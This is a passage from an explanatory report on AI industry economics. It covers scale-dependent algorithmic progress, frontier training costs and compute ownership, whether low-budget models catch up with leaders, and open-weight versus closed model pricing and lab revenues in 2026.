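The other change that mattered more at scale was Chinchilla's rule for dividing compute between model size and training text. Earlier advice put too much compute into size, and the resulting inefficiency grew with compute budgets. At the compute of a typical notable model of 2023, about 10²² operations, Gundlach and colleagues attribute a factor of 352 to the Transformer, 3.7 to the Chinchilla rule, and 2.6 to everything else they included. These multiply to a total gain of about 3,360 times, and the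 first two account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

Google researchers published the Transformer, so anyone could use it, but it helped large developers most. By the figures in the table, switching from LSTMs to Transformers multiplied effective compute by 26 for a developer with 10¹⁸ operations and by 340 for one with 10²². The gap between them in effective compute therefore grew from 10,000-fold to about 130,000-fold. A small developer may also fail to recognise such an advance, because at the scale it can test, the new method may look only slightly better than the old one.

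The evidence for this is thin at the scales that matter. The LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ operations, so the estimate for 2023 extends the curves by about five orders of magnitude. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% moves the total gain from 3,360 to anywhere between 485 and 35,860. A wrong exponent would not be surprising, since researchers took years to learn how to scale Transformers well and nobody has put the same effort into LSTMs.

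Mertens and colleagues found mixed support for this in their data. They estimate shared progress at a factor of about 50 among the major developers' larger models and under 2 among their smaller ones, though the second estimate is too noisy to distinguish from no progress. When they tested whether compute had become more valuable over time, as it would if new methods worked best at scale, the estimates suggested that it had but were not statistically significant. The weak result is understandable because the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule both predate their data.

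Some later methods probably also help more at larger scale, as the Transformer does. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which the benefit of a mixture of experts increases with compute. One estimated a 7-fold compute saving at 10²² operations and the other a 20-fold saving at 10²⁰. The essay also argues that reinforcement learning probably depends on scale, though it reports finding no conclusive evidence. A model must sometimes solve a problem to learn from its successes, and a weak model may never do so.

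Better data is a rival explanation for the fast progress. In September 2026 the Dwarkesh Podcast published an experiment that combined public training recipes with public text collections, both from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ operations per model. On a set of fairly easy tests, newer data was worth a factor of 12.0 and newer recipes a factor of 3.7. Together they were worth a factor of about 15, less than their product of 44.

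Data quality may matter less in a large model, which has enough capacity to learn from both mediocre and good text. Forethought cites a study in which filtering data helps at low compute but becomes harmful at high compute. New recipes may also keep very large training runs from failing, a benefit the experiment couldn't measure.

Estimates of the overall pace of improvement vary widely, from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year in Epoch AI's review. Anson Ho, who wrote the review, guesses tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 50-fold. He also accepts the criticism that the estimate he and his colleagues published in 2024 assumed all labs had equally good methods at any given time. Correcting for that could make estimated progress as much as nine times slower. The developer terms in Mertens and colleagues' equation partly fix this problem.

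### The price of a frontier run

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that continued after Grok 4's release in July 2025, the largest run at the end of 2026 would take around 5 × 10²⁷ operations. The labs don't publish the figures needed to confirm this.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&amp;D compute spending*, convert operations into money with this formula:

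cost = operations / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The peak speed of an H100 or H800 is 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. The cost estimate assumes that pretraining runs achieve 15% to 35% of that speed, a fraction called utilisation, and that chips rent for $1.50 to $3 an hour. At 25% utilisation and $2 an hour, Grok 4's run would take 560 million chip-hours and cost $1.1 billion. Across the full ranges, the cost would be between $600 million and $2.8 billion. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI's cost estimates up to July 2026, in which the most expensive run cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4. Those estimates are lower partly because they count hardware wear and energy instead of rent.

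The final run is a small part of what a lab spends on research computing:

| Company and period | Research compute spending | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

Most of the rest pays for experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never release. The regression counts only the compute that trained each released model, so if a lab spends $4 billion on experiments and finds a better recipe, the benefit appears under "developer" or in the residual. Some of the secret sauce therefore comes from compute the lab used earlier, and a rival that couldn't afford as many experiments would find it hard to reproduce independently.

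A rival can copy the findings, though, if they leak or if the lab's models reveal them. Denain and Wu reason that a company behind the frontier should need fewer experiments and so spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits this pattern but Z.ai doesn't, and MiniMax's share falls to about 12% without its video models. Three companies are too few to show whether the pattern holds.

### Who uses the chips and who owns them

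Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five American labs were using at the end of 2025, expressed as the equivalent number of H100s:

| Lab | H100 equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
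| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

OpenAI had about 103,000 chips two years earlier. It used roughly half of its 2025 compute for research and training, and that half could have repeated Grok 4's training run in about a month. MiniMax's $141 million would rent only about 8,000 chips for a year at $2 per chip per hour.

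The gap in spending has since grown. OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's computing and infrastructure bill at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. These totals include the cost of serving customers.

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of this hardware. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as OpenAI's main suppliers, and Amazon and Google as Anthropic's. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* reports that Google alone holds about a quarter of the AI computing power sold since 2022, and that three quarters of Google's share comes from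 chips it designed.

Chinese developers have less compute. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest. But Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad, and Epoch AI's ownership figures exclude smuggled chips.

Compute protects the American labs less than their spending suggests, because a competitor with enough money can rent it too. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that all five labs together probably used less than half. Even SpaceX, which has a frontier lab, rents capacity to Anthropic and Google. Google is better protected than OpenAI or Anthropic because it owns its chips and can decide how many to rent to its rivals.

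## Whether cheap models catch up in the long run

Even a lab that can rent more chips than any rival gets less from each additional one. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach and colleagues argue that the leading labs will eventually lose most of their advantage as a result. They compare a leading developer, whose training budget grows every year, with a "meek" one whose budget stays fixed, at $1,000 in their main example. The meek developer's models still improve, because chips get cheaper and training methods get better for everyone. The leader's models improve faster, but both developers are approaching the same floor in the scaling formula. Once the leader is close to that floor, more spending improves its models very little, and the meek developer catches up.

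### The gap in loss

Suppose two developers start with the same budget, and so with the same reducible loss, R. Each year, cheaper chips and better methods multiply the effective compute that a dollar buys by s. The leader also multiplies its spending by g. After t years the gap between them is

gap = R × [s^(−αt) − (s × g)^(−αt)]

The floor is the same for both developers, so it cancels out. Gundlach and colleagues assume that hardware improves 1.4-fold a year and methods 2.8-fold, so s is about 3.9. They also assume that the leader's spending grows 3.6-fold a year. The table uses the rounder values s = 4 and g = 3, with α = 0.154 and R = 1. Both developers start with $100 because, by the scaling formula in the first section, a reducible loss of 1 corresponds to roughly the compute used to train Karpathy's $100 *nanochat* model.

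| Years | Leader's budget | Reducible loss, fixed budget | Reducible loss, leader | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | $300 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.13 | 1.2 |
| 3.4 | $4,200 | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 1.8 |
| 10 | $5.9 million | 0.118 | 0.022 | 0.10 | 5.4 |
| 20 | $349 billion | 0.0140 | 0.0005 | 0.01 | 29 |

The gap is widest after ln[ln(s × g) / ln s] / (α × ln g) years, which is 3.4 years with the growth rates used here and 3.3 with the original ones. Murray's *The rise of smaller 'meek models' could democratize AI systems* gives roughly five years for the same simulation, which doesn't match the formula.

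The gap grows and shrinks more slowly when α is smaller. Ferbach and colleagues got an α of 0.074 from one of their fits. With that value and the same starting loss, the gap would reach the same height after about seven years and take about 21 years to fall back to 0.10.

The number of years by which the fixed-budget developer trails the leader never stops growing. After ten years the lag is 4.4 years, meaning its model is as good as the leader's was after 5.6 years. After twenty years the lag is nearly nine years, although the gap in loss has almost vanished.

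By this model, the labs' lead over some developers with small budgets should already be shrinking. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the advantage over a developer with GPT-2's 2019 budget peaked in the early to mid 2020s. But the labs' sales grew rapidly after that. OpenAI's annualised revenue had passed $40 billion by August 2026 (You and Bye, 2026, *An update on AI’s most important number*). Customers are evidently paying for something that a gap in loss doesn't measure.

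### Bounded and unbounded measures

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, revises the original argument. It shows that whether cheap models catch up depends on how one measures performance.

If an answer requires T correct tokens and the reducible loss per token is L, the chance that all of them are right is roughly e^(−LT). When mistakes are rare, the chance of an error is about L × T, so halving the reducible loss halves the error rate. This treats the tokens as independent, which they aren't, but it lets us read the ratio of two models' reducible losses as the ratio of their error rates. By this estimate, the fixed-budget model makes about 5.4 times as many mistakes as the leader's after ten years, and about 29 times as many after twenty.

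Suppose each step of a job depends on one token. After twenty years, the fixed-budget model gets 98.6% of steps right and the leader's model gets 99.95%. Someone who needs a single step will hardly notice the difference. In a job of a thousand steps, the leader's model succeeds 62% of the time and the fixed-budget model succeeds about once in a million attempts.

The general result covers any measure P that varies smoothly with training compute C and never falls as C rises. Fogelson and colleagues call a measure "meek" if

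P(bᵗ × C₀) − P(aᵗ × C₀) → 0 as t grows

for every starting compute C₀ and every pair of growth rates b > a > 1. They call all the others "mighty". Any measure with an upper bound is meek, because both developers end up just under the same ceiling. An unbounded measure is meek only if it grows more slowly than log log C, meaning that P(C) / log log C tends to zero. The proof needs one further condition, that the slope of P plotted against log log C eventually only rises or only falls.

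The double logarithm comes from comparing two exponentials. In the example above, effective compute grows as 12ᵗ for the leader and 4ᵗ for the other developer. Their natural logarithms are 2.48t and 1.39t, each plus the same constant, so the difference still grows every year. Taking logarithms again gives a difference that approaches ln(2.48 / 1.39), or 0.58. Any measure that grows faster than log log C leaves a lasting gap, and few measures grow more slowly. Going from 10²⁰ operations to 10⁴⁰ raises log log C only from 3.8 to 4.5.

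Fogelson and colleagues give the example of two software engineers who use coding agents. One checks the agent's work every few hours and wants it to be right as often as possible. The agent's success rate can't exceed 100%, so this engineer will see less and less difference between an expensive model and a cheap one. The other wants to hand over longer and longer tasks at a tolerable error rate. Tasks can always get longer, so this engineer keeps benefiting from the expensive model.

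Both engineers' measures can come from the same trend. METR found that the length of task a model completes half the time doubled about every seven months. Fogelson and colleagues start both developers at GPT-4 in March 2023 and have the fixed-budget one follow the same path at 55% of the speed. Their constants give these values:

| Years after GPT-4 | Task length, leader | Task length, fixed budget | Success on 4-hour tasks, leader | Success on 4-hour tasks, fixed budget |
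|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 hours | 22 minutes | 24% | 11% |
| 5 | 37 hours | 2.6 hours | 87% | 41% |
| 10 | 14,000 hours | 67 hours | 99.9% | 92% |

In Fogelson and colleagues' projection, the gap on four-hour tasks rises to 46 points and then falls to 8, while the gap in task length keeps growing. They present the projection as stylised, not as a forecast. A task of 14,000 hours is about seven years of full-time work, far longer than anything METR has tested.

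The projection assumes that task length keeps rising as a power of compute. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) checked this on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose members share a training method but differ in compute. A power law fitted fairly well over about four orders of magnitude, with some levelling off at the top. They inferred many of the task lengths from scores on other tests, and they don't regard the evidence as decisive.

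In chess, cheap computing has caught up for some uses but not for others. Any budget smartphone can now beat the world champion, and a win rate against humans can't exceed 100%, so a person who wants an unbeatable opponent has no reason to pay for more computing. Engines that play each other can still gain from it, and their strength relative to other engines may have no limit.

### Where fluency belongs

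Fogelson and colleagues don't classify fluency, but under their theorem it is a bounded measure, at least for text of a fixed length, because a paragraph can't be more than fully grammatical and coherent. Small models have already closed most of the gap in fluency on simple stories. When GPT-4 graded both models' grammar, TinyStories-33M scored within a third of a point of GPT-4.

Fixed length is an important condition, because there is no obvious limit to the length over which a model can stay coherent. A 300-page report, for example, has to be consistent from beginning to end. The quality needed in persuasive writing may have no limit either, since a legal brief has to be better than the other side's.

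Gundlach and colleagues also calculate how much text an ideal observer needs to tell which of two models better predicts human writing. For a 5% chance of error, the number of tokens needed is about 2.65 divided by the loss gap. In the worked example, that is 13 tokens when the gap is widest and about 200, or roughly a paragraph, after twenty years. This observer knows the probability that each model gave to every token. A person reading two models' prose has much less information and would need far more text.

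### The gaps so far

Measurements of real models show some convergence, mostly where the theory predicts it. The MMLU exam has a maximum score of 100%, and Understanding AI reports that frontier models have all scored between 88% and 93% since 2024. Researchers responded by writing harder tests, including Humanity's Last Exam, on which Claude Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by ten points in July 2026. These tests also have maximum scores, but as long as people can write harder ones, the leader can lose its advantage on each old test and still have one on the newest.

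LM Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers, turns the votes into Elo ratings, which have no upper limit. In *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) found that from July 2024 to September 2026 the gap between first and tenth place fell by 53%, and the gap between first and fiftieth fell by 66%. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader rose 2.4-fold. Developers also improved most in the categories where they were weakest, with their next model gaining an extra 4.8 points for every additional 10 points they trailed.

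Raman and colleagues suggest that diminishing returns could produce this pattern because a developer that is behind has more easy improvements left, but they don't claim to have shown the cause. The theorem doesn't predict that scores on an unbounded scale will converge when one developer's budget is fixed and the other's is growing, so the pattern must have another explanation. The lower-ranked developers have probably raised their budgets too. Voters may also be unable to tell which of two good answers is better, in which case the ratings would converge even if the models' abilities didn't.

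Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which is also open-ended, shows less sign of convergence. Epoch AI found that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models of September 2024, more than twice the pace of other models. Open-weight models have stayed about four months behind during that rise.

### If spending stops growing

The leader in the worked example starts by spending $100 and spends $349 billion in year twenty. At the same growth rate, a lab that starts at $1 billion, about the estimated cost of training Grok 4, would spend $59 trillion in year ten, nearly twice the annual output of the United States.

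For now, spending is growing at least as fast as the example assumes. Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. But the largest cloud companies' capital spending is projected to grow more slowly, from $770 billion in 2026 to just over $1 trillion in 2027, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The labs' spending can grow faster than that total for a while if they take a larger share of it. After that, Epoch AI points out, chip production would have to accelerate, which would require dramatic economic changes.

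Gundlach and colleagues tested what happens if the leader's spending levels off after five years and found little effect on the gap in loss. In the worked example, the gap at ten years would be 0.07 instead of 0.10. The effect is larger on the ratio, which would stop growing at 2.3. The fixed-budget developer would remain about four years behind instead of falling further back.

That calculation assumes that methods keep improving at the old rate. Whitfill and colleagues doubt this because researchers need compute to find better methods. In their model, methods improve in the long run at a rate proportional to the growth rate of experimental compute. If spending stalled, that compute would grow only as fast as chips improve, about 1.36-fold a year instead of 4.1-fold, and methods would improve 1.25-fold a year instead of 2.8-fold. As a result, s would fall from about 4 to 1.7, and the gap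 in loss would shrink by 8% a year instead of 19%.

A low-budget developer therefore depends on the big labs' experiments, and a spending slump would slow its own progress even if it seemed to help it catch up. Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute limits research more than the supply of researchers does. Their model leaves out the possibility that AI systems speed up the discovery of new methods without much extra compute, which would make progress less dependent on spending.

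### If progress stops being shared

The argument also assumes that everyone gets the better methods. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) pointed out in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that cheaper training helps the leader too. A leader that keeps some of its methods secret gains even more.

Suppose the leader's effective compute still grows 12-fold a year, but secrecy cuts the shared part from 4-fold to 2-fold. The gap after ten years would be 0.32 instead of 0.10, and would take about 22 years to fall to 0.10. Fogelson and colleagues note that bounded measures still converge as long as shared progress doesn't stop entirely. If new methods help large budgets most, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the Transformer, convergence would also take longer but would still happen.

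Copying the leader also becomes less useful as the gap narrows, because there is less left to copy. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a study of what would happen if a leading developer halted, includes this effect in its model. It considers a follower six months behind and uses another group's proposal that catching up would take about a year. The extra six months are needed because the follower has to make more of the progress by itself.

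The formula may not apply at all to some of the labs' newest training. Its floor is the unpredictability of human text, but a model that learns by trial and error can acquire skills that no human text contains. Gundlach and colleagues say they are unsure whether their argument holds for such training, which now accounts for much of the progress in programming.

### What a slow convergence is worth to a business

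A temporary advantage can be enough for a lab. In the worked example, the gap in loss grows for more than three years and takes ten to fall to half its peak, which is long enough to sell several generations of models. At a discount rate of 10%, a dollar of profit in twenty years is worth about 15 cents today, so an investor would care much more about the first few years than about the long run. Jayson Lynch, who co-wrote the original paper, told Murray that companies can think of scale as "a short-term strategy" and should consider what to build on the advantage before it fades.

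For a customer with a fixed requirement, the lab's advantage can end long before cheaper models catch up. Someone who needs 90% success on four-hour tasks can switch to a cheaper model as soon as it reaches 90%, even if the leading model succeeds 99.9% of the time. But a customer who pays for the longest task a model can finish, or who has to beat a competitor using another model, has a reason to keep buying the best.

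The meek developer in the model also differs from frontier labs' real rivals, such as Moonshot, in having a fixed budget. A developer that always spent a tenth as much as the leader, with the same methods, would have an error rate about 1.4 times the leader's every year. On unbounded measures it would never catch up, but its lag wouldn't keep growing as it would with a fixed budget.

Customers don't have to train a model to benefit from this. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the effective size of model that can be run on a fixed inference budget grows about ninefold a year, so people who only run models catch up much sooner than people who train them. Epoch AI has estimated that a single gaming card can run models as good as the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier, although, as with larger open models, the real lag may be longer. Someone still has to train those models and release the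 weights, so the threat to frontier labs comes from a company that has a large and growing budget and gives its models away, or sells them for little more than the cost of running them.

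## Prices, customers and revenue in 2026

Kimi K3, released in July 2026, gave customers of OpenAI and Anthropic a new alternative. It scored about three points below the best closed model on a broad index of tests, and any company with enough hardware could run it. The months since then are the closest thing to a market test of whether a lab can charge more for a slightly better model. If it can't, customers should leave or prices fall to little more than the cost of running the models.

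### Open models on OpenRouter

OpenRouter is a marketplace where developers can use hundreds of models through one account. In the week of K3's launch, its top five models by tokens processed were Chinese open-weight models from Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*. The shift had therefore begun before K3. By early December, OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* had seven Chinese models in the top ten. One version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash processed 77.8 trillion tokens in a week, more than the other nine combined. Claude Opus 5.5 came fourth with 9.8 trillion.

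At Vercel, which runs a similar service, the open models' share of tokens rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August, according to *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026). The average price per token on Vercel fell by 23.2%, according to *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026).

Spending has shifted much less than tokens have. Nicolas gives most of these figures for paid use of OpenRouter:

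| | January 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Open models' share of tokens | 32% | 70% |
| Average price per million tokens, closed models | $1.21 | $0.52 |
| Average price per million tokens, open models | $0.28 | $0.084 |
| Closed models' share of spending | 90% | 72% |

(The 90% follows from the other January figures.)

Nicolas points out that closed models cost 4.3 times as much as open ones in January and 6.2 times as much in October. Over the same period, closed models' share of spending fell by 18 points. *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that total spending on OpenRouter rose 7.6-fold between early January and mid-November. Spending on closed models therefore rose about sixfold, despite their smaller share.

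The premium may also have grown partly because developers changed which models they bought. If users of open models moved to smaller ones, such as DeepSeek's Flash, the average open price would fall even if no model changed its price. The Stochastic Parrot's *Open models cost a fifth of closed ones* (2026), an automated analysis of 358 list prices, put the premium at 5.6 and found no clear trend since 2023. Its margin of error is wide, ranging from a fall of a fifth a year to a near doubling each year.

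OpenRouter's paid figures leave out most of the labs' business. As EconoTimes explains, they exclude subscriptions, direct purchases from the labs and customers who bring their own accounts. They also exclude free models, which the public ranking includes. Dataconomy describes how free promotions have inflated token counts in that ranking. At the October prices, the paid models in December's top ten would bring in just under $20 million a week, or about $250 million a quarter. Anthropic alone had $17 billion of revenue in the third quarter.

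The OpenRouter marketplace was also small beside the labs' own services. In late 2025 it processed about 1 trillion tokens a day, against 8.6 trillion on OpenAI's service for developers, according to *State of AI*, a study by the venture capital firm a16z. Its users aren't typical either, because they have chosen a service designed for comparing models. A company that has settled on Claude has little reason to go through a marketplace. OpenRouter's data therefore shows what buyers do when switching is easy.

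### Three points behind, or beaten at nearly every price

Mozilla found in September that the best open model trailed the closed leader by three points at 60% of the price. Village's *Closed AI models now dominate the price-performance frontier* (2026) seems to contradict this. It found at the end of October that an open model was the best buy at only 3% of budgets, down from 41% in June.

Mozilla compared models at the top of the Artificial Analysis index, using list prices per token. It also found that the open model scored two points below Claude Fable 5 and cost 30% as much. The leading closed model therefore cost about half as much as Fable 5, so the closed labs were already selling top models for less than their own most expensive products.

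Village identified the model a customer should buy at each of 201 budgets, ranging from 1% to 300% of GPT-5's cost per task. The most capable model the customer can afford wins each budget. A model slightly weaker than a rival at the same price therefore wins none, so small changes can greatly alter the results. In June, DeepSeek V4 Flash alone won nearly a third of the budgets. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Luna in September and GPT-6.1 Terra in October, those two models and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 won most of them.

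Both findings can be true, because an open model can be a bargain compared with the most expensive closed model but worse value than a cheaper closed one. The measures also differ, since a model with a low price per token can be expensive per task if it generates many tokens before answering.

The 3% also depends on the range of budgets. Village spaced them evenly on a logarithmic scale, so about 40% of them lie between 1% and 10% of GPT-5's cost. When it widened the range to between 0.3% and ten times GPT-5's cost, the open share rose to 16%, because tiny open models win at the lowest budgets. The 3% is also a low point over time. At the end of each quarter since the start of 2024, the open share has been between 6% and 52%, with an average of about 26%. It has typically jumped after the release of a cheap, strong open model, usually from DeepSeek, and fallen by about half within a quarter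 as closed labs responded.

Village sells software and produced these scores with its own tool, so its figures need checking against Artificial Analysis. Village doesn't name Kimi K3.1 Pro among the open winners, although it was second only to Claude Opus 5.5 on the Artificial Analysis index. Unless Kimi K3.1 Pro costs about as much per task as Opus 5.5, it should have won the budgets just below Opus 5.5's cost. It came out only eight days before Village's cut-off, so Village may not have had enough results for it yet.

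Artificial Analysis supports the general direction. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) found that GPT-6.2 Sol matched the score of the earlier GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task. Closed labs clearly became much more competitive on price in the autumn, but the exact figure of 3% is less certain.

### What a better model is worth

Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year, or by half every 3.2 months. Open models take roughly four months to catch up, and in that time the cost falls by a factor of 2.4. A lab that released nothing new for four months would have to cut its price by more than half to stay competitive.

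Other measurements give different rates of price decline. Mozilla found that the price per token of the cheapest model as good as GPT-4 fell about 60-fold in 45 months, or threefold a year. Village measured the cost per task at a more recent level of performance, and reports that a task costing 79 cents with GPT-5 at its launch now costs about 2 cents, a fall of roughly 20-fold a year. It also found that cheaper models are catching up with newer models faster than they did with older ones.

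Amazon released an open model, Ergo, on 1 December. It passed 65% of tasks on Amazon's own coding test at a tenth of the cost of Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026).

Suppose an attempt costs $1 with Opus and 10 cents with Ergo. On 100 tasks, Opus costs $90 more and fails 20 fewer times, so the customer pays $4.50 for each failure avoided. If a failure costs more than that to find and fix, Opus is cheaper overall. An engineer paid $60 an hour earns $4.50 in four and a half minutes, so many companies would pay ten times the price for Opus.

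But if software can detect the failures, the customer can give every task to Ergo and pass only the 35% that fail to Opus. This costs an average of 45 cents a task instead of $1, and solves at least as many tasks as Opus alone. Anthropic's revenue falls from $1 a task to 35 cents.

Companies seem to be moving towards this kind of division. Gillin reports that they still use frontier models but are learning to match the model to the job. One software executive told him that most work by AI agents isn't hard, and that companies using frontier models for it were paying for far more capability than they needed.

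### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn

Anthropic (2026) priced its first public share offering at $83 a share on 18 November, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*. It had to publish its accounts to do so. OpenAI is still private, and most of its figures come from leaks. These are the results for July to September 2026:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
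|---|---|---|
| Revenue | about $10 billion | $17 billion |
| Growth on the previous quarter | about 50% | 47% |
| Operating result | loss of $13.5 billion | loss of $0.6 billion |
| Adjusted operating result | loss of $10.9 billion | profit of about $2.5 billion |

The Anthropic column is based on *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI's growth rate and operating loss come from *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026), and its revenue and adjusted loss come from *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (The Next Web, 2026). Anthropic's adjusted result excludes share-based pay and the cost of matching employees' charitable donations.

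Anthropic's revenue was 12 times what it had been a year earlier, though growth had slowed sharply from 144% in the second quarter. The company also returned to a loss after making an operating profit of $974 million in that quarter, which it attributes mainly to expensive short-term contracts for computing power. OpenAI lost about $1.35 for every dollar of revenue, compared with $1.60 in 2025, when its revenue was $13.07 billion. The 2025 figures come from press reports of OpenAI's audited accounts, cited by Cape Fear Advisors in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

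Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged in two months and about 20% below its internal target. OpenAI also expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026. The company responds that it is "rapidly growing" and that its annualised revenue from businesses doubled in the third quarter.

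Annualised revenue is a projection, and the simplest way to calculate it is to multiply a recent month's sales by 12. Landymore reports that OpenAI combines subscription income with a forecast of how much customers will use its products. OpenAI declined to explain its method to Forlini.

The labs also count sales through partners differently. If a customer pays $100 for Claude through Amazon's cloud service and Amazon keeps $20, Anthropic records $100 of revenue and $20 of selling costs, as Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains. A company that counts only its own share would record $80. This affects the comparison with OpenAI. In September the press put OpenAI's annualised revenue at $70 billion. *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower* (Wheatley, 2026) describes how share prices across the industry fell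 in October when a much lower figure came out. According to Axios' *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026), the $70 billion included partners' sales in full, as Anthropic's revenue does. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue multiplied by four is $68 billion, so on the same accounting the two companies may have been much closer in size than the table implies.

Anthropic's largest losses are a poor measure of how its business is doing. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reported that the company had a net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of the year. Anthropic had borrowed by selling notes that investors could convert into shares. As the company's value rose, so did the value of the notes, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss even though no money leaves the company. The research firm Sacra attributes $21.9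 billion of the third quarter's $23.3 billion net loss to changes of this kind. In the first nine months of the year, Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used.

### Are models commodities?

A commodity is a product, such as coal or oats, that buyers treat as the same no matter who sells it. Competition pushes its price towards the cost of making one more unit, so sellers earn little above that cost. Critics of the labs' valuations expect the same to happen to language models.

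Open models change price more often than closed ones. Over the 90 days to 19 November, overfeed.news' *OpenRouter price changes* (2026) recorded the list prices of 421 paid models. Of the 732 price changes, 97% were to open models. Almost half of the open models changed price at least once, compared with 6% of the closed ones. Any company with the hardware can host an open model and undercut other hosts, while only the owner or a chosen partner can sell a closed model.

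Closed models don't fit the description of a commodity. Buyers on OpenRouter pay six times as much for them as for open models, even though switching is easy. Anthropic's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers, is also higher than a commodity seller could sustain. Nicolas cites calculations that put it at 85% on Anthropic's own accounts, or about 65% after counting payments to cloud partners and the cost of serving free users.

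Supporters of the commodity view could answer that it is still early. One investor told Axios that open models will eventually handle 95% of companies' queries. Even then, the effect on the labs would depend on prices. If every query used the same number of tokens and closed models cost 6.2 times as much as open ones, the 5% of queries that went to closed models would account for a quarter of spending. Mozilla's technology chief, Raffi Krikorian, told Axios that cheaper models can cost up to 50 times less for routine work. At that ratio, the same 5% would account for 72% of spending.

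OpenRouter data suggest that growth in usage may not keep making up for falling prices. EconoTimes reports that a measure of how strongly usage responds to price fell from 5.5 in the second quarter to 1.2 in the fourth. Any value above 1 means that cheaper tokens raise total spending. In the latest four weeks, developers used 39% more tokens but spent about the same. If the value falls below 1, further price cuts will reduce total spending, at least on this marketplace.

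### Open weights as a ceiling on prices

The technology analyst Nick Patience makes the more limited claim that open models "don't need to win market share to set the price" (Patience 2026, *Patience on AI*). A customer who could use K3 won't pay more for Claude than the price of K3 plus whatever the difference in quality is worth. That difference may be worth nothing for a routine summary but several dollars a task for difficult programming.

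Anthropic told investors that lower-priced new model versions and contractual discounts had reduced its third-quarter revenue by about $600 million compared with the second quarter, or 5% of second-quarter revenue. The labs mostly lower prices by releasing a cheaper model and leaving the old one's price alone, which is why closed models' list prices so rarely change.

It is unclear how much of this pressure comes from open models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also compete with one another, and by October most of the best buys in Village's comparison were OpenAI's. Village's history suggests that open releases matter, since closed labs have repeatedly responded to them with something cheaper, but cheap closed models might have come anyway.

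Patience's claim also understates how much open models have gained. On OpenRouter, their share of spending rose from about 10% in January to 28% in October. Their share can be far lower elsewhere. Swift mentions another large marketplace where open models account for 29% of usage but less than 4% of spending. The ceiling can also rise. In August, DeepSeek raised its output price by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6, the first increase by an open-model developer that Mozilla recorded.

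### A lead that has to be renewed

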